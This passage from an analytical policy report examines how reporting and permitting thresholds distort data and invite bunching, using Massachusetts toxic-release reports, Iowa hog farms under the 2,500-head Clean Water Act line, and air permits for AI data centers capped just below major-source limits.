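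The amount of a chemical that a plant uses is also a poor guide to how much it releases. In Massachusetts, where plants report both, the amount used, the type of chemical, the industry and the year together explain only about 7% of the variation in releases. A plant just below the threshold could therefore release almost none of its solvent or nearly all of it.

Some plants could also avoid reporting by diluting a chemical. In 2021 the threshold for PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals, was only 100 pounds, but plants could ignore any PFAS that made up less than 1% of a mixture. The environmental advocacy group EWG (2021) argued that companies could design their mixtures to exploit this exemption, but it didn't measure how many did. In February 2025 the Massachusetts Department of Environmental Protection (MassDEP) reminded plants that the exemption no longer applies to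 PFAS.

### Why 3,758 reports stopped

Massachusetts collects data that the federal inventory does not. Its Toxics Use Reduction Act of 1989 requires plants to report how much of each chemical they use as well as how much they release, and the state form has an optional question for plants that have stopped reporting a chemical. Lori Snyder Bennear used both to estimate the size of the truncation bias. She published her results in the journal *Regulation & Governance* as Bennear (2008), *What do we really know*. The detailed figures below come from a longer working paper, which appears under the name Lori Snyder in the workshop's proceedings, EPA's *Corporate Environmental Behavior and the Effectiveness of Government Interventions* (2004).

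From 1990 to 1999, 1,092 plants in the state filed 23,200 chemical reports. They usually faced a single threshold of 10,000 pounds for manufacturing, processing and other use combined. In 3,758 cases, a plant reported a chemical one year but not the next. Plants answered the optional question in 1,271 of these cases, about a third.

| Reason for no longer reporting | Cases | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
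| Use below the threshold but above zero | 844 | 66.4% |
| Chemical not used this year | 96 | 7.6% |
| Switched to a different chemical | 87 | 6.8% |
| Use eliminated without a substitute | 60 | 4.7% |
| Decline in business | 31 | 2.4% |
| Other | 153 | 12.0% |

Only about a fifth of the answers meant that the plant had stopped using the chemical. Treating a missing report as a zero would therefore be wrong for the chemical's use in most of these cases, though not necessarily for its release. The most common explanation under "other" was that the state had taken the chemical off its list.

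The plants that answered may not be typical. Before they stopped reporting, their releases averaged 16,749 pounds, close to the 18,102 pounds for plants that didn't answer. But the two groups differed in their mix of industries and years by more than chance would explain. Bennear treats the answers as reasonably representative and tests how much the results depend on that assumption.

### Distance from the threshold

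Bennear then fits a logit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, to 1,251 of the cases in which the plant's reason for no longer reporting is recorded. The model predicts whether the plant had gone below the threshold or stopped reporting for another reason, based on how far above the threshold it had been the year before, how much it released, its industry and the year.

Distance is a strong predictor of whether a plant had gone below the threshold. The estimated probability is 60% for a typical case. It rises by 6.5 percentage points if the distance is reduced by a tenth of its average, and by 3.1 points if releases are reduced by a tenth of their average.

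Bennear expected this pattern if managers watch the threshold, because a plant only slightly over it can get below it cheaply. But the pattern would appear even if no manager had heard of the threshold. A plant that used 11,000 pounds can fall below 10,000 in a slow year, while one that used 300,000 pounds and then stopped reporting has more likely stopped using the chemical or closed. The model also covers only chemicals that plants stopped reporting, so it can't show whether plants near the threshold were unusually likely to stop.

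Bennear used the model mainly to fill in the missing answers. She counted a plant as having gone below the threshold if the model put the chance of that above 50%. This added 1,786 of the 2,482 cases without a usable answer, or 72%.

### Three versions of the missing releases

Nobody knows what these plants released after they stopped reporting, so Bennear calculates three versions. Suppose a plant's last report showed 500 pounds.

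- **As reported:** the plant releases nothing from then on. Anyone who simply adds up the public data makes this assumption.
- **Projected:** the plant's releases keep shrinking at the rate typical of plants that still report. Total releases shrink by about 5% a year and on-site releases by about 20%. After eight years, the 500 pounds would be about 330 if they were total releases, or 84 if they were on-site releases.
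- **Worst case:** the plant releases 500 pounds every year forever.

On-site releases go into the air, water or ground at the plant. Total releases also include waste sent elsewhere for disposal or recycling, so they overstate pollution. Bennear includes only chemicals and industries that the state law covered from the start, so that changes in the law don't affect the trend.

| | As reported | Projected | Worst case |
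|---|---|---|---|
| Total releases, 1991 (million pounds) | 43.3 | 45.2 | 45.3 |
| Total releases, 1999 | 20.0 | 28.8 | 31.3 |
| **Fall in total releases** | **53.9%** | **36.4%** | **30.9%** |
| On-site releases, 1991 | 17.6 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
| On-site releases, 1999 | 5.1 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| **Fall in on-site releases** | **70.9%** | **64.6%** | **37.6%** |

In the worst case, 23 of the 53.9 percentage points in the first column come from plants that stopped reporting but kept releasing. That is 43% of the reported fall, which Bennear rounds to "up to 40%" in the published abstract. The gap grows over time because each year's missing releases add to those from earlier years. By 1999, on-site releases in the worst case are 134% higher than the reported figure. (The working paper's table prints 113.8%, but the text has 134%, which matches the underlying numbers.)

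In the projection, missing reports account for about a third of the reported fall in total releases but only 9% of the fall in on-site releases. On-site releases are closer to what people usually mean by pollution, and their reported trend is nearly right unless plants behave very differently once they stop reporting.

The result for total releases also depends on the years compared. Reported off-site transfers rose sharply between 1990 and 1991, and reported total releases dropped by 13 million pounds in 1999 alone. Measured from 1990, reported total releases fell by 36.7%, but the actual fall could be as small as 0.6%, so missing reports could account for almost the whole decline. From 1991 to 1998, missing reports could account for up to 83% of the decline. For on-site releases, the maximum share is between 43% and 47% whichever of these periods is used, so that estimate is more dependable.

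### How bad is the worst case?

Assuming that a plant's releases never change after it stops reporting is pessimistic, since releases were falling at plants that kept reporting. Bennear defends the assumption with 287 cases in which a plant dropped below the threshold for a chemical and later began reporting it again. On average, these plants released 796 pounds more in their first report after the gap than in their last report before it. But they resumed reporting because their use of the chemical had gone back up, and Bennear acknowledges that plants that stayed below the threshold probably released less.

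The worst case also relies heavily on the model's estimates for plants that gave no answer. If Bennear counts only plants that said they were below the threshold, missing releases could explain only 14.8% of the reported decline in total releases and 16.7% of the decline in on-site releases. Those figures are probably too low for a worst case, because they leave out any plants that had gone below the threshold but gave no answer.

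Tom Beierle of the research institute Resources for the Future, who commented on the paper at the workshop, pointed out that all three versions start from the same first-year total, which leaves out plants that were already below the threshold when reporting began. If those plants had large and steady releases, the true percentage fall would be smaller than in any of the three versions, even the worst case.

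Even in the worst case, on-site releases fall by more than a third between 1991 and 1999. The data show that on-site pollution at these plants very probably fell, but not by how much.

### Ranking the plants

Truncation distorts comparisons between plants more severely. Bennear sorts plants into four groups each year by their reported releases, then sorts them again using the worst-case figures. If few plants change groups, the public rankings are sound.

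More than half of the rankings change. The working paper's table for total releases shows that 45% stay the same (2,950 of 6,590), so 55% change. The working paper and the 2008 abstract both give the error as up to 45% of rankings, but that is the share that stays the same. For on-site releases, the printed 43% is also the share that stays the same, and 57% change.

Ranking plants by reported total releases is least reliable for the cleanest group. In the worst case, 66% of the plants in that group move to a dirtier one after the correction, while 24% of those in the dirtiest group move to a cleaner one. A plant that looks clean in public records may only have dropped below the threshold, but a large polluter usually still ranks as one after the correction.

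Part of this error comes from how the groups are formed. Nearly half of the rankings based on reported data fall in the cleanest "quarter", presumably because so many plants tie at or near zero. Separating them into equal quarters using the worst-case figures changes at least 22% of all rankings. Because of the ties, in many cases the public data can't be used to distinguish a dirty plant from a clean one. That is a real weakness, but "wrong 55% of the time" makes it sound as though the data often rank the dirty plant as cleaner.

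### Did plants aim for the threshold?

Earlier accounts of this research put more emphasis on strategic behavior. Bennear titled a 2005 version *Strategic Response to Regulatory Thresholds*, and Stavins and Miller (2004) described the strategic responses as significant in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report to EPA on the grant behind the work. The 2008 title refers only to inferences from the data, which is closer to what the evidence supports.

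The optional question can't reveal a plant's motive because its answer choices mix outcomes ("below the threshold but above zero") with reasons ("decline in business"). A plant that lost a big customer and used less solvent could truthfully choose either. The 66.4% therefore includes an unknown number of plants that never thought about the threshold.

Beierle also suggested that managers may have reported lower use because Massachusetts was explicitly encouraging plants to use fewer toxic chemicals. Lower use can reduce the risk of accidents at the plant and during transport, even if routine releases stay the same. The program's success and avoidance of its reporting rules would look the same in these data.

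Plants in Massachusetts have a financial reason to stay below the reporting threshold. Under MassDEP's *Toxics Use Reduction Reporting Instructions* (2025), a plant over a threshold pays a toxics use fee and must plan every other year for ways to use less. A plant at 10,300 pounds could avoid both requirements for that chemical by cutting its use by 3%. Some managers have surely noticed this, but Bennear's study doesn't estimate how many.

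### The missing half of the histogram

The usual test would be to count plants by how much of a chemical they use and look for a spike just below 10,000 pounds. Even the Massachusetts data don't allow this, because plants below the threshold generally don't file. MassDEP's training presentation, *Toxics Use Reduction Act (TURA) Online Reporting*, tells plants to file only if they have to and warns that reporting a chemical below the threshold may generate an automatic invoice. A researcher could still look for a shortage of plants just above 10,000 pounds.

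The federal data are worse for detecting bunching because they don't give the amount used on either side of the threshold. No later study appears to have found a spike below the federal thresholds, but this is weak evidence that plants don't bunch there, since the inventory could not show even a very large spike. Marion and West could measure bunching in hired contractors' hazard scores in Massachusetts because the state kept the scores on both sides of the cutoff.

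Bennear's percentages don't carry over to the country as a whole. Average releases at Massachusetts plants were 22,971 pounds, compared with 166,368 elsewhere, so more of the state's plants may be near a threshold. Massachusetts also pushes plants harder to reduce their chemical use. But the federal thresholds are higher and apply separately to each activity, so plants can use more of a chemical without reporting it. Bennear declines to give a national estimate.

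### What EPA learned by lowering a threshold

EPA can change the thresholds, but according to the Federal Register (2006), the statute requires that reports still cover a substantial majority of releases. To check this, the agency needs an estimate of the releases that plants don't have to report.

The problem came up when EPA proposed a lower threshold for lead. The Mercatus Center's *TRI Reporting of Lead and Lead Compounds* objected that the agency had no quantitative analysis of how much lead the reports would cover at different thresholds. The objection was fair, but such an analysis was hard to do partly because of the existing thresholds.

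EPA cut the reporting threshold for lead to 100 pounds for 2001. The number of plants reporting lead rose from 1,997 to 8,444, and reported releases rose from 374 million pounds to 443 million. Plants that had not reported lead the year before accounted for 33.5 million pounds, or less than 8% of the new total. The old thresholds had therefore captured most of the pounds but missed about three quarters of the plants. That may be acceptable for a national total, but it's much less so for someone who lives next to one of the roughly 6,400 missing plants, which released about 5,200 pounds each on average. EPA had estimated that the wider reporting would cost $80 million in its first year.

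The change also created a way to check Bennear's assumptions. At the 2004 workshop, John Dombrowski, an official in EPA's TRI program, suggested looking at plants that had stopped reporting a persistent chemical such as lead and then had to start again when its threshold fell. Their new reports would show their releases at levels of use that had previously been exempt. These plants would provide a much better test than the 287 that returned because their use had risen, but no one appears to have published such a test.

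### Finding out what happens below the line

A regulator that collects information only above a threshold can't tell whether the threshold is in the right place or whether parties are bunching just below it. The same problem arises for any rule if the quantity it measures is private below the threshold, as training compute is when AI developers don't disclose it.

Where a threshold triggers expensive duties, regulators can set a much lower one for reporting, as California does for greenhouse gases. This solution doesn't work for the inventory because reporting is itself the duty. Bennear notes that only abolishing the thresholds would remove the bias completely, but surveying a random sample of plants below them would at least measure it, at a fraction of the cost.

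An easier step is to ask plants why they have stopped reporting. Bennear recommended adding such a question to the federal form. Dombrowski replied at the workshop that this was "not going to happen" and that EPA was considering higher thresholds to reduce paperwork. EPA's 2026 instructions, however, let a plant state voluntarily that it fell below a threshold, and whether the cause was pollution prevention, an exemption or something else, such as a decline in business. These options distinguish between plants' reasons better than the old Massachusetts question did.

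But neither the state nor the federal government asks for the most important figure, the amount of the chemical a plant still uses. The one-page form in MassDEP's *TUR/NA* (2023) has boxes for "did not use", "below threshold" and "eliminated", but no space for a quantity. A final report of the amounts still used and released would show whether a plant had stopped at 9,900 pounds or 900, and whether its pollution had fallen too. Reporting the amount used would take almost no extra work, since the plant already has to calculate it to know it's exempt.

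## Hog farms below 2,500 head

The US Census of Agriculture counts hog farms above and below a regulatory threshold, and public monitors in Iowa measure the water downstream of many of them. Economists have used these records to study how farmers responded to a stricter rule and what happened to the pollution. They cannot study changes in pollution with the air permit files or the toxic release reports.

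### What changes at 2,500 hogs

The Clean Water Act forbids a "point source" to discharge pollutants into national waters without a permit, and it lists concentrated animal feeding operations as point sources. EPA decides which farms qualify. Since 1976 its main threshold has been 1,000 "animal units", or 2,500 hogs weighing over 55 pounds each. Under current federal regulations, farms with 750 to 2,499 such hogs are covered only if they meet further conditions, such as discharging manure into a stream through a ditch or pipe.

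For almost three decades, crossing the threshold often changed little. A large farm didn't need a permit if it would spill manure only in a storm expected once in 25 years, and farmers largely judged for themselves whether they qualified. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Permit Regulation and Effluent Limitation Guidelines* (2003) kept the hog threshold but added requirements for farms above it. Every large farm had to apply for a permit unless it could show that it had no potential to discharge. It also had to follow a nutrient management plan, which matches the manure spread on each field to the soil and crops. New large hog farms could not discharge at all, although EPA accepted storage big enough for a once-in-a-century storm as meeting this standard.

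EPA concentrated on large operations because they produce most of the manure. It expected the rule to cover about 15,500 of the country's 238,000 feeding operations. Those 15,500 produced 300 million of the more than 500 million tons of manure a year.

EPA (2003) put the cost for large hog farms at $24.9 million a year, an average of about $6,300 for each of 3,924 farms. EPA thought 204 of them might close. The cost varies a lot between farms because those without enough cropland to spread their manure nearby have to rent land or pay to haul the manure away.

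A cost of $6,300 is enough to discourage farmers from going slightly over the threshold. Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012) cites industry profits of $10 a hog in 2011 and a forecast of $17 for 2012. Finishing farms, which fatten pigs for market, sell a little over two hogs a year for each one they hold at a time. At those profits, a farm would have to hold roughly 170 to 290 more hogs to earn an extra $6,300 in a year, so a farmer planning for 2,600 hogs would do better to stop at 2,499.

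But farmers usually add whole barns, and a common size is 1,200 hogs. A farmer who left out a third barn would give up $27,000 to $46,000 a year, far more than EPA's estimate of the average cost. Leaving it out could still make sense for a farm with unusually expensive manure disposal, or for a contract grower who receives only part of the profit. The owner could also build the third barn somewhere else as a separate farm.

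### A break in the farm census

Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, looked for this behavior in the census. They studied finishing farms because nearly all of the animals there are heavy enough to count toward the 2,500. *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size* (Sneeringer and Key, 2012) reports that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth through 2,500 head in 2002 but broke sharply there by 2007. They estimate that 8% of the farms that would otherwise have had 2,500 to 5,000 hogs stayed just below the threshold, and up to 23% in some states. Farms in that size range are a minority of all hog farms.

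Two standard barns hold 2,400 hogs, so farms could cluster just below 2,500 head even without the rule. Sneeringer and Key (2010) checked this in *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture*, a preliminary version of the study, by comparing farms the size of one, two and three barns. The table gives each group's share of all finishing farms with at least 100 hogs. The last column gives the share that a smooth curve predicts.

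| Hogs on the farm | 1997 | 2002 | 2007 | Predicted, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200–1,299 | 2.1% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| 2,400–2,499 | 0.9% | 1.6% | 3.3% | 0.7% |
| 3,600–3,699 | 0.6% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Standard barns produce clusters, since the shares of farms at one, two and three barns are all well above the curve. But only the share at two barns (2,400 head), just below the threshold, doubled between 2002 and 2007. Sneeringer and Key subtract the average excess at one and three barns from the excess at two, which lowers the 2007 excess from 262 farms to 153. A simple before-and-after comparison gives nearly the same answer, because the unadjusted excess at two barns rose by 155 farms over those five years.

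The adjustment lowers the avoidance rate in this version from 7.6% to 4.6%, but it may remove some real avoidance. A 1,200-hog barn is also just below the 1,250 hogs at which Iowa starts to require a manure management plan. Builders may have settled on 1,200 partly because of rules like this one, in which case the standard barn size is a form of avoidance.

The 2,500-head threshold was already decades old when the new duties began. For 1997 and 2002, the preliminary study found no excess of farms at 2,400 head beyond what standard barn sizes explain. Round numbers and barn sizes would have affected those counts too, so the excess that appeared by 2007 probably came from the new duties.

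The state figures are less reliable. Chicago Policy Review reports avoidance of around 20% in Ohio and Missouri and less than 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. But in the preliminary version, Ohio's unadjusted rate was already 18.5% in 2002, before the federal rule took effect, and had barely changed by 2007. Several states had tightened their own livestock rules around 2000, and Ohio's farmers may have been responding to those. The state may also have had too few farms for a stable estimate.

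### Farms built small

*Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) attributes the avoidance "primarily" to farms that entered the industry just below the threshold. The avoidance rate was 10.5% among new entrants, compared with 7.7% overall.

Staying below 2,500 head costs much less for a new farm than for an existing one that would have to shrink. A farmer who empties one of three barns saves on feed and labor but still has to pay off the building, while a farmer who hasn't built yet can save the whole cost of the third barn.

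Existing large farms do not appear to have shrunk on balance. The preliminary study compared four states where bunching appeared after 2002 (Iowa, Minnesota, Missouri and North Carolina) with seven where it did not. Farms that started with 2,500 to 4,999 hogs grew at about the same rate in both groups, although some may have shrunk while others expanded. Farms with 750 to 2,499 hogs grew about ten percentage points less over five years in the four states than in the other seven, as one would expect if some owners were keeping their herds below the threshold.

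However, that comparison showed even larger slowdowns among farms that the threshold should affect much less, those with fewer than 750 hogs and those with 5,000 or more. The two groups of states probably differed in other ways, so the count of farms at 2,400 is better evidence than the growth rates.

Even if existing farms never changed size, a rule that affects mainly new construction could have changed the mix of farm sizes quickly. About half of the finishing farms in the 2007 census did not match any farm in the 2002 census, though some of these were probably old farms under new operators.

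Avoidance at the design stage is also harder for a regulator to spot. A farm that shrinks from 3,600 hogs to 2,400 has records of the cut, but if an owner considers three barns and builds two, an inspector finds an ordinary 2,400-hog farm in full compliance. The evidence appears only when someone counts many farms and finds an unusual number just below the threshold. An AI developer can likewise choose the size of a training run before it starts.

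### Ammonia downstream

Iowa raises about a third of US hogs. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) links the state's regulatory records of hog farms to readings from water monitors downstream. The data run from 2000 to 2012, according to Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025).

Chen and colleagues estimate that the 2003 rule lowered ammonia concentrations downstream of large farms by 6 to 8 percentage points. The university gives this as 6–8%, a more natural unit for a concentration. Consistent with the rule's purpose, the reductions were largest in months with heavy rain, when manure is most likely to overflow from storage or wash off fields. The study found little or no improvement in phosphorus, which feeds algae, or in dissolved oxygen, which fish need.

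Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt from the new requirements. These farms were also becoming more numerous relative to large ones. When the economists combined the two changes, they could not distinguish the rule's overall effect on water quality from zero.

To separate the two effects, they planned to use difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes over time at some sites with changes at others. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2018), in *Size-Based Regulations, Productivity, and Environmental Quality*, a poster on the early plan, set out an equation that in simplified form reads:

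log(pollution) = a + b₁M + b₂C + weather + place and time effects + error

Here a is a constant for each farm that accounts for lasting local conditions such as soil. M is 1 if the farm needs a state manure plan and 0 if it doesn't, and C is 1 if the farm is federally regulated as a large farm and 0 if it isn't. The time effects account for statewide changes. Because M and C have separate coefficients, an improvement downstream of large farms can't offset a deterioration downstream of smaller ones in the estimates. Calculating the net effect then requires weighting each change by the number of farms of that size.

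### How much of the offset is avoidance?

The estimate for large farms is fairly convincing because the farms don't control the monitors and the rainfall pattern supports the expected mechanism. The result changed slightly between versions. *Sized-based Regulation and Environmental Quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2024) reported a fall of 6 to 9 points and a modest gain in oxygen that is mostly absent from the published study.

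The rule's net effect is harder to establish, because growth in mid-sized farms counts against the rule only if the rule caused it. Chen-Ti Chen, the lead author, says in the university's release that the rule "incentivized many smaller and mid-sized operations to enter the industry". It surely did so in some cases. *Environmental Regulation of Hog Feeding Operations* (Chen and Lade, 2018) shows a sharp spike just below 2,500 head in Iowa's own records, which are separate from the census.

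But avoidance probably explains only a small share of Iowa's mid-sized farms. Chen and Lade count about 7,800 Iowa operations with at least 100 hogs in 2017, about 3,000 of them above the threshold. In the preliminary census study, the unadjusted avoidance rate for Iowa was about 9%. If that rate still held, roughly 300 of the 4,800 or so smaller farms would be avoiding the threshold. That estimate misses owners who stopped at 2,000 instead of 2,400, so the true number could be higher. Other farmers will have chosen a medium size because two barns suited them or because they had cropland for only that much manure.

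Moving hogs to smaller farms also lowers pollution elsewhere. If an owner builds two farms of 2,400 hogs instead of one of 4,800, ammonia rises downstream of the two smaller farms but not downstream of where the large farm would have been. If pollution depends on the number of hogs, the only loss is the 6–8% reduction that the rule would have achieved for those 4,800 hogs. Such avoidance could reduce the rule's benefit, but it couldn't eliminate it while thousands of large farms still complied.

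Something else must explain a complete offset. Iowa's hog herd was growing anyway, and exempt farms may have handled manure less carefully. Large farms may also have sent manure to fields near the smaller ones to comply with their nutrient plans. The rule would have caused that transfer of manure, but not the general growth of the industry. The effect, which the economists can't distinguish from zero, could also be an improvement too small for the monitors to detect.

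*Chronic and Acute Water contamination from Animal Feeding Operations* (Palandri, 2025) provides independent evidence that additional farms pollute. Using Iowa data from 2004 to 2017, it finds that each additional hog operation upstream raised average ammonia by 11.7% and phosphorus by 10.9%. Pollution also increased with the total number of animals, which supports the assumption in the two-farm example. Palandri reports that farms below the federal threshold contribute to the pollution, although the main estimates pool farms of all sizes.

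### Iowa's own thresholds

An Iowa farm with 2,400 hogs still needs a state manure management plan, which the farmer must update every year. Iowa also scores proposed sites on manure storage, effects on neighbors and distance from water, and a proposal needs at least half of the available points. These rules are lighter than those for farms with 2,500 hogs or more. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms even though many of them already had state manure plans.

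Iowa also requires a construction permit for farms with more than about 2,500 hogs, the same size at which the federal rule begins. In 2008, after industry and environmental groups had both sued, EPA stopped requiring every large farm to apply for a federal permit. Only large farms that discharge now need one, and Palandri finds that the overwhelming majority in Iowa and North Carolina operate without it. Iowa's construction permit may therefore explain as much of the spike in the state's records as the Clean Water Act does, and the same could be true for part of the fall in ammonia.

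Gabriel Lade, who co-wrote the study, says the federal rules "probably deserve a rethink". Before the 2003 rule, one of EPA's proposals would have regulated every operation above 500 animal units, or 1,250 hogs. That would have covered the farms with two standard barns, but a farm with one 1,200-hog barn would have been just below the threshold.

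## Backup generators and gas plants at AI data centers

Companies that build data centers for AI already use synthetic minor permits, mostly for diesel backup generators. A large site may need more than a hundred generators, because a power failure can destroy a running computation. Some developers also build their own gas plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

Data centers that don't share a site with other polluting equipment generally get synthetic minor permits, according to *Intro to Data Centers and Air Quality* (Barnes, 2025), a presentation to an advisory committee of Pennsylvania's environmental agency. Barnes is a private consultant who has worked on such permits in Virginia and Maryland since 2017, so this is a practitioner's summary, not an official count. She estimates that each generator runs about ten hours a year for routine testing, so a cap rarely restricts its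 use.

### Two permits, for Amazon and Google

In December 2023, Virginia's Department of Environmental Quality gave Amazon a permit for 108 diesel generators at five data centers in Herndon, near Washington (Virginia DEQ, 2023). The permit caps the generators' nitrogen oxide emissions at 96.03 tons a year, 4% below the 100-ton threshold that applies in most of Northern Virginia.

Each generator may run for up to 500 hours a year, but the fuel limit allows only about 38 hours with the whole fleet at full power. At the hourly emission rates in the permit, running the fleet at full power for 500 hours would emit about 1,240 tons. Amazon must meter each engine's fuel continuously, add up the previous 365 days' use every day, and test the exhaust of 16 engines. An inspector could check these limits much more easily than many of those in the gas permits that EPA's Inspector General audited.

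Amazon was also doing what the regulator recommends. Virginia DEQ's *Data Center Air Permits Guidelines* (2025) advise developers to avoid exceeding the major-source threshold at any stage of construction.

Google's data center in Lenoir, North Carolina, has a looser permit. Tapaha Dynamics holds the permit, but its address matches the one in Data Center Map's *Google Lenoir Data Center*. In May 2025 the state let the site add 43 diesel generators to its existing 120 without changing its cap of 250 tons of nitrogen oxides. The cap keeps the site out of major-source construction review, but it still needs a Title V operating permit because its potential to emit exceeds 100 tons.

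North Carolina Division of Air Quality's *Review of Application 1400204.24A* (2025) puts the enlarged fleet's potential emissions at 2,611 tons, based on 500 hours per generator. The agency appears to have made an arithmetic error, multiplying horsepower by 1.341 to get kilowatts when it should have divided. Dividing gives about 1,450 tons. The engine makers' full-power emission rates, which the agency also lists, give about 2,070 tons. At those rates, the old fleet could have run at full power for about 94 hours a year before reaching the cap, and the enlarged fleet can run for about 60 hours.

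Google's emissions have so far stayed far below the cap. The site emitted 20.5 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2023, the most in five years. But the reviewers found that the old permit didn't specify how to calculate those emissions and lacked a carbon monoxide limit it should have had. They added the calculation method and left the missing limit for a later revision. The state treated the expansion as a minor modification, which required no public notice.

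Neither permit shows how much of the computing is for AI. North State Journal's *Google expands Lenoir data center with $1B investment* (2026) links the site's latest expansion to demand for AI, but Google has run a data center there for more than 15 years.

### Applications that stop just short

The closest thing to a bunching test for data centers comes from Texas. In *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026), the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight identified 38 data centers in the state that had received minor permits for on-site power since 2024, covering more than 2,100 diesel generators. More than half of the data centers had estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under a threshold.

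Floodlight doesn't define "just under" or estimate how many sites would fall in that range without the rule. Still, chance is an unlikely explanation, because an applicant can set its permitted emissions by choosing how many hours its generators may run.

OpenAI and Oracle's Project Jupiter, a campus under construction in southern New Mexico, came even closer. The original plan had 41 gas turbines in two power plants, and the Albuquerque Journal reported the plants' projected emissions as 248.9 and 249.97 tons.

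| Site | Nitrogen oxides in the permit or application (tons a year) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Herndon, Virginia | 96.03 | 100 |
| Vantage, San Antonio area, Texas | 99.8 | 100 |
| CyrusOne, Whitney, Texas | 249.1 | 250 |
| Google, Lenoir, North Carolina | 249.9 (corrected to 250 in 2025) | 250 |
| Project Jupiter, east plant | 248.9 | 250 |
| Project Jupiter, west plant | 249.97 | 250 |

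Colin Cox, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told Microgrid Knowledge that the developers justified two permits by saying that the two pieces of land don't touch. He argued that a strip of land between two plants with the same owner shouldn't matter. Oracle (2026) said it expected actual emissions to be well below the permitted levels. In April 2026 the developers dropped the turbines in favor of a single fuel cell plant (Bowling 2026, *NM Project Jupiter data center developers announce new plans for generating power*). The table therefore shows their original request.

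In 2024 the developers of OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, got minor permits for ten gas turbines and 62 diesel generators. A year later they applied for a major permit to add 41 turbines. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, told Floodlight that all the equipment belonged in one permit. The developer, Crusoe, said the first ten turbines would provide only backup power. Under EPA's guidance on sham permits, whether the minor permits were valid depends largely on what the developers were planning in 2024.

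### How much of the allowance data centers use

In Northern Virginia, data centers emit only about 4 to 7% of what their permits allow. Damian Pitt and colleagues at Virginia Commonwealth University calculated this for 138 sites from the state regulator's data, though some sites were using 30% or more of their allowance.

Data centers leave a large part of their permitted emissions unused. Sierra Club's *A Secret Coal Plant in the DC Suburbs* finds that permits for about 10,500 generators across Virginia allow a total of nearly 13,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, including 4,200 tons from Amazon's sites in Northern Virginia. A study for the state legislature put the worst case for Northern Virginia at 9,000 tons, about half of what all sources there usually emit, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia Regulators Weigh Expanded Use of Data Center’s Polluting Generators*. Pitt and colleagues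 estimate that data centers emitting at their permit limits would produce 33% of the region's total. This agrees with the state study, because adding 9,000 tons to the usual 18,000 or so would make data centers responsible for a third.

So most of these caps prevent very little pollution in an ordinary year. They could matter in a long blackout or if the grid needed extra power. During a winter storm in January 2026, federal energy officials let a grid operator call on data centers' generators, according to VCU.

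A site that generates its own power uses much more of its permitted emissions. Vantage's VA2 data center in Loudoun County has run mainly on eight gas turbines since April 2024. Virginia DEQ's *Stationary Source Assessment (SSA)* (2026) reports that VA2 emitted 44.7 tons of nitrogen oxides in 2025, or 47% of its 95-ton limit. The agency describes a large gap between actual and permitted emissions as typical because data centers install so much spare capacity. VA2 would reach its limit if its emissions slightly more than doubled, compared with a twentyfold increase for a site using 5% of its limit.

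### What EPA changed

EPA has taken four steps since late 2025 that affect power for data centers.

| Date | Step | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2025 | A web page collecting Clean Air Act guidance for data centers | Published guidance; changes no rule |
| January 15, 2026 | New standards for gas turbines | Final, but one exclusion needs a further rule |
| July 16, 2026 | A memo exempting plants with no grid connection from the Acid Rain Program | Guidance, not a binding decision on any plant |
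| July 2026 | A proposal to let states decide whether the public can comment on minor-source permits | Comments closed August 21; no final rule appears to have followed |

The web page collects advice on staying a synthetic minor source and on when EPA counts neighboring sites separately. Gibson Dunn also points to a September 2025 letter on the page, in which EPA said that a developer may build the parts of a site that don't emit pollution before getting an air permit. A company can therefore put up the buildings while it waits for permission to install the generators. This makes a delay less costly, but the company also commits more money to the site before the public review ends.

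The turbine standards may matter more. They exempt some rarely used turbines from Title V, unless the turbine is itself a major source or is located at one. They also create a category for smaller turbines used temporarily for less than 24 months. In *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026), the law firm Clark Hill doubts that a rarely used turbine could meet a data center's needs. It also describes a possible exclusion for portable turbines. If EPA adopts emission standards for them as mobile engines, their emissions would no longer count toward a site's total for construction permits.

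The July memo has a narrower effect, because a plant without a grid connection must still comply with construction permit rules. According to WilmerHale's *Islanded, But Not Unregulated or Unchallenged*, the memo's only example is a planned gas plant of about 500 megawatts serving one data center.

The proposal on public comment drew thousands of responses. The American Petroleum Institute argued that Congress left this choice to EPA and the states. A group of 193 local organizations wrote that they often learn of a project only after construction begins. Ohio supported the change but said it could keep its current 30-day comment period (Rives 2026, *Air permits for data centers heated topic ahead of EPA rule revision*).

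### San Antonio and Covington: when is a site one source?

Regulators add up the emissions from neighboring equipment only if it is under common control. Common control is hard to judge at data centers, because one company often owns the computers and another supplies the power.

Vantage owns two data center campuses in San Antonio, and VoltaGrid supplies their power. In 2024 and 2025 the two companies obtained four minor permits for two gas plants with a combined capacity of 423 megawatts and for 151 diesel generators. Environmental groups sent a notice of intent to sue on July 22, 2026. The groups estimated the potential emissions at about 5,600 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, according to Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Take Legal Action Against Illegal Data Center and Power Plant*.

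The groups argue that before building, the companies should have sought major-source permits, which involve public hearings and the best available controls. WilmerHale describes counting a data center and its power plant together as a novel argument. The companies can cite the permits that Texas issued, and will probably argue that they are separate businesses. Showing that they are separate would answer only part of the case, because the groups also say that the gas plants alone are large enough to need major-source permits.

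The groups filed suit on September 21, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* describes Vantage and VoltaGrid as AI data center developers, but it is unclear which AI companies use the campuses.

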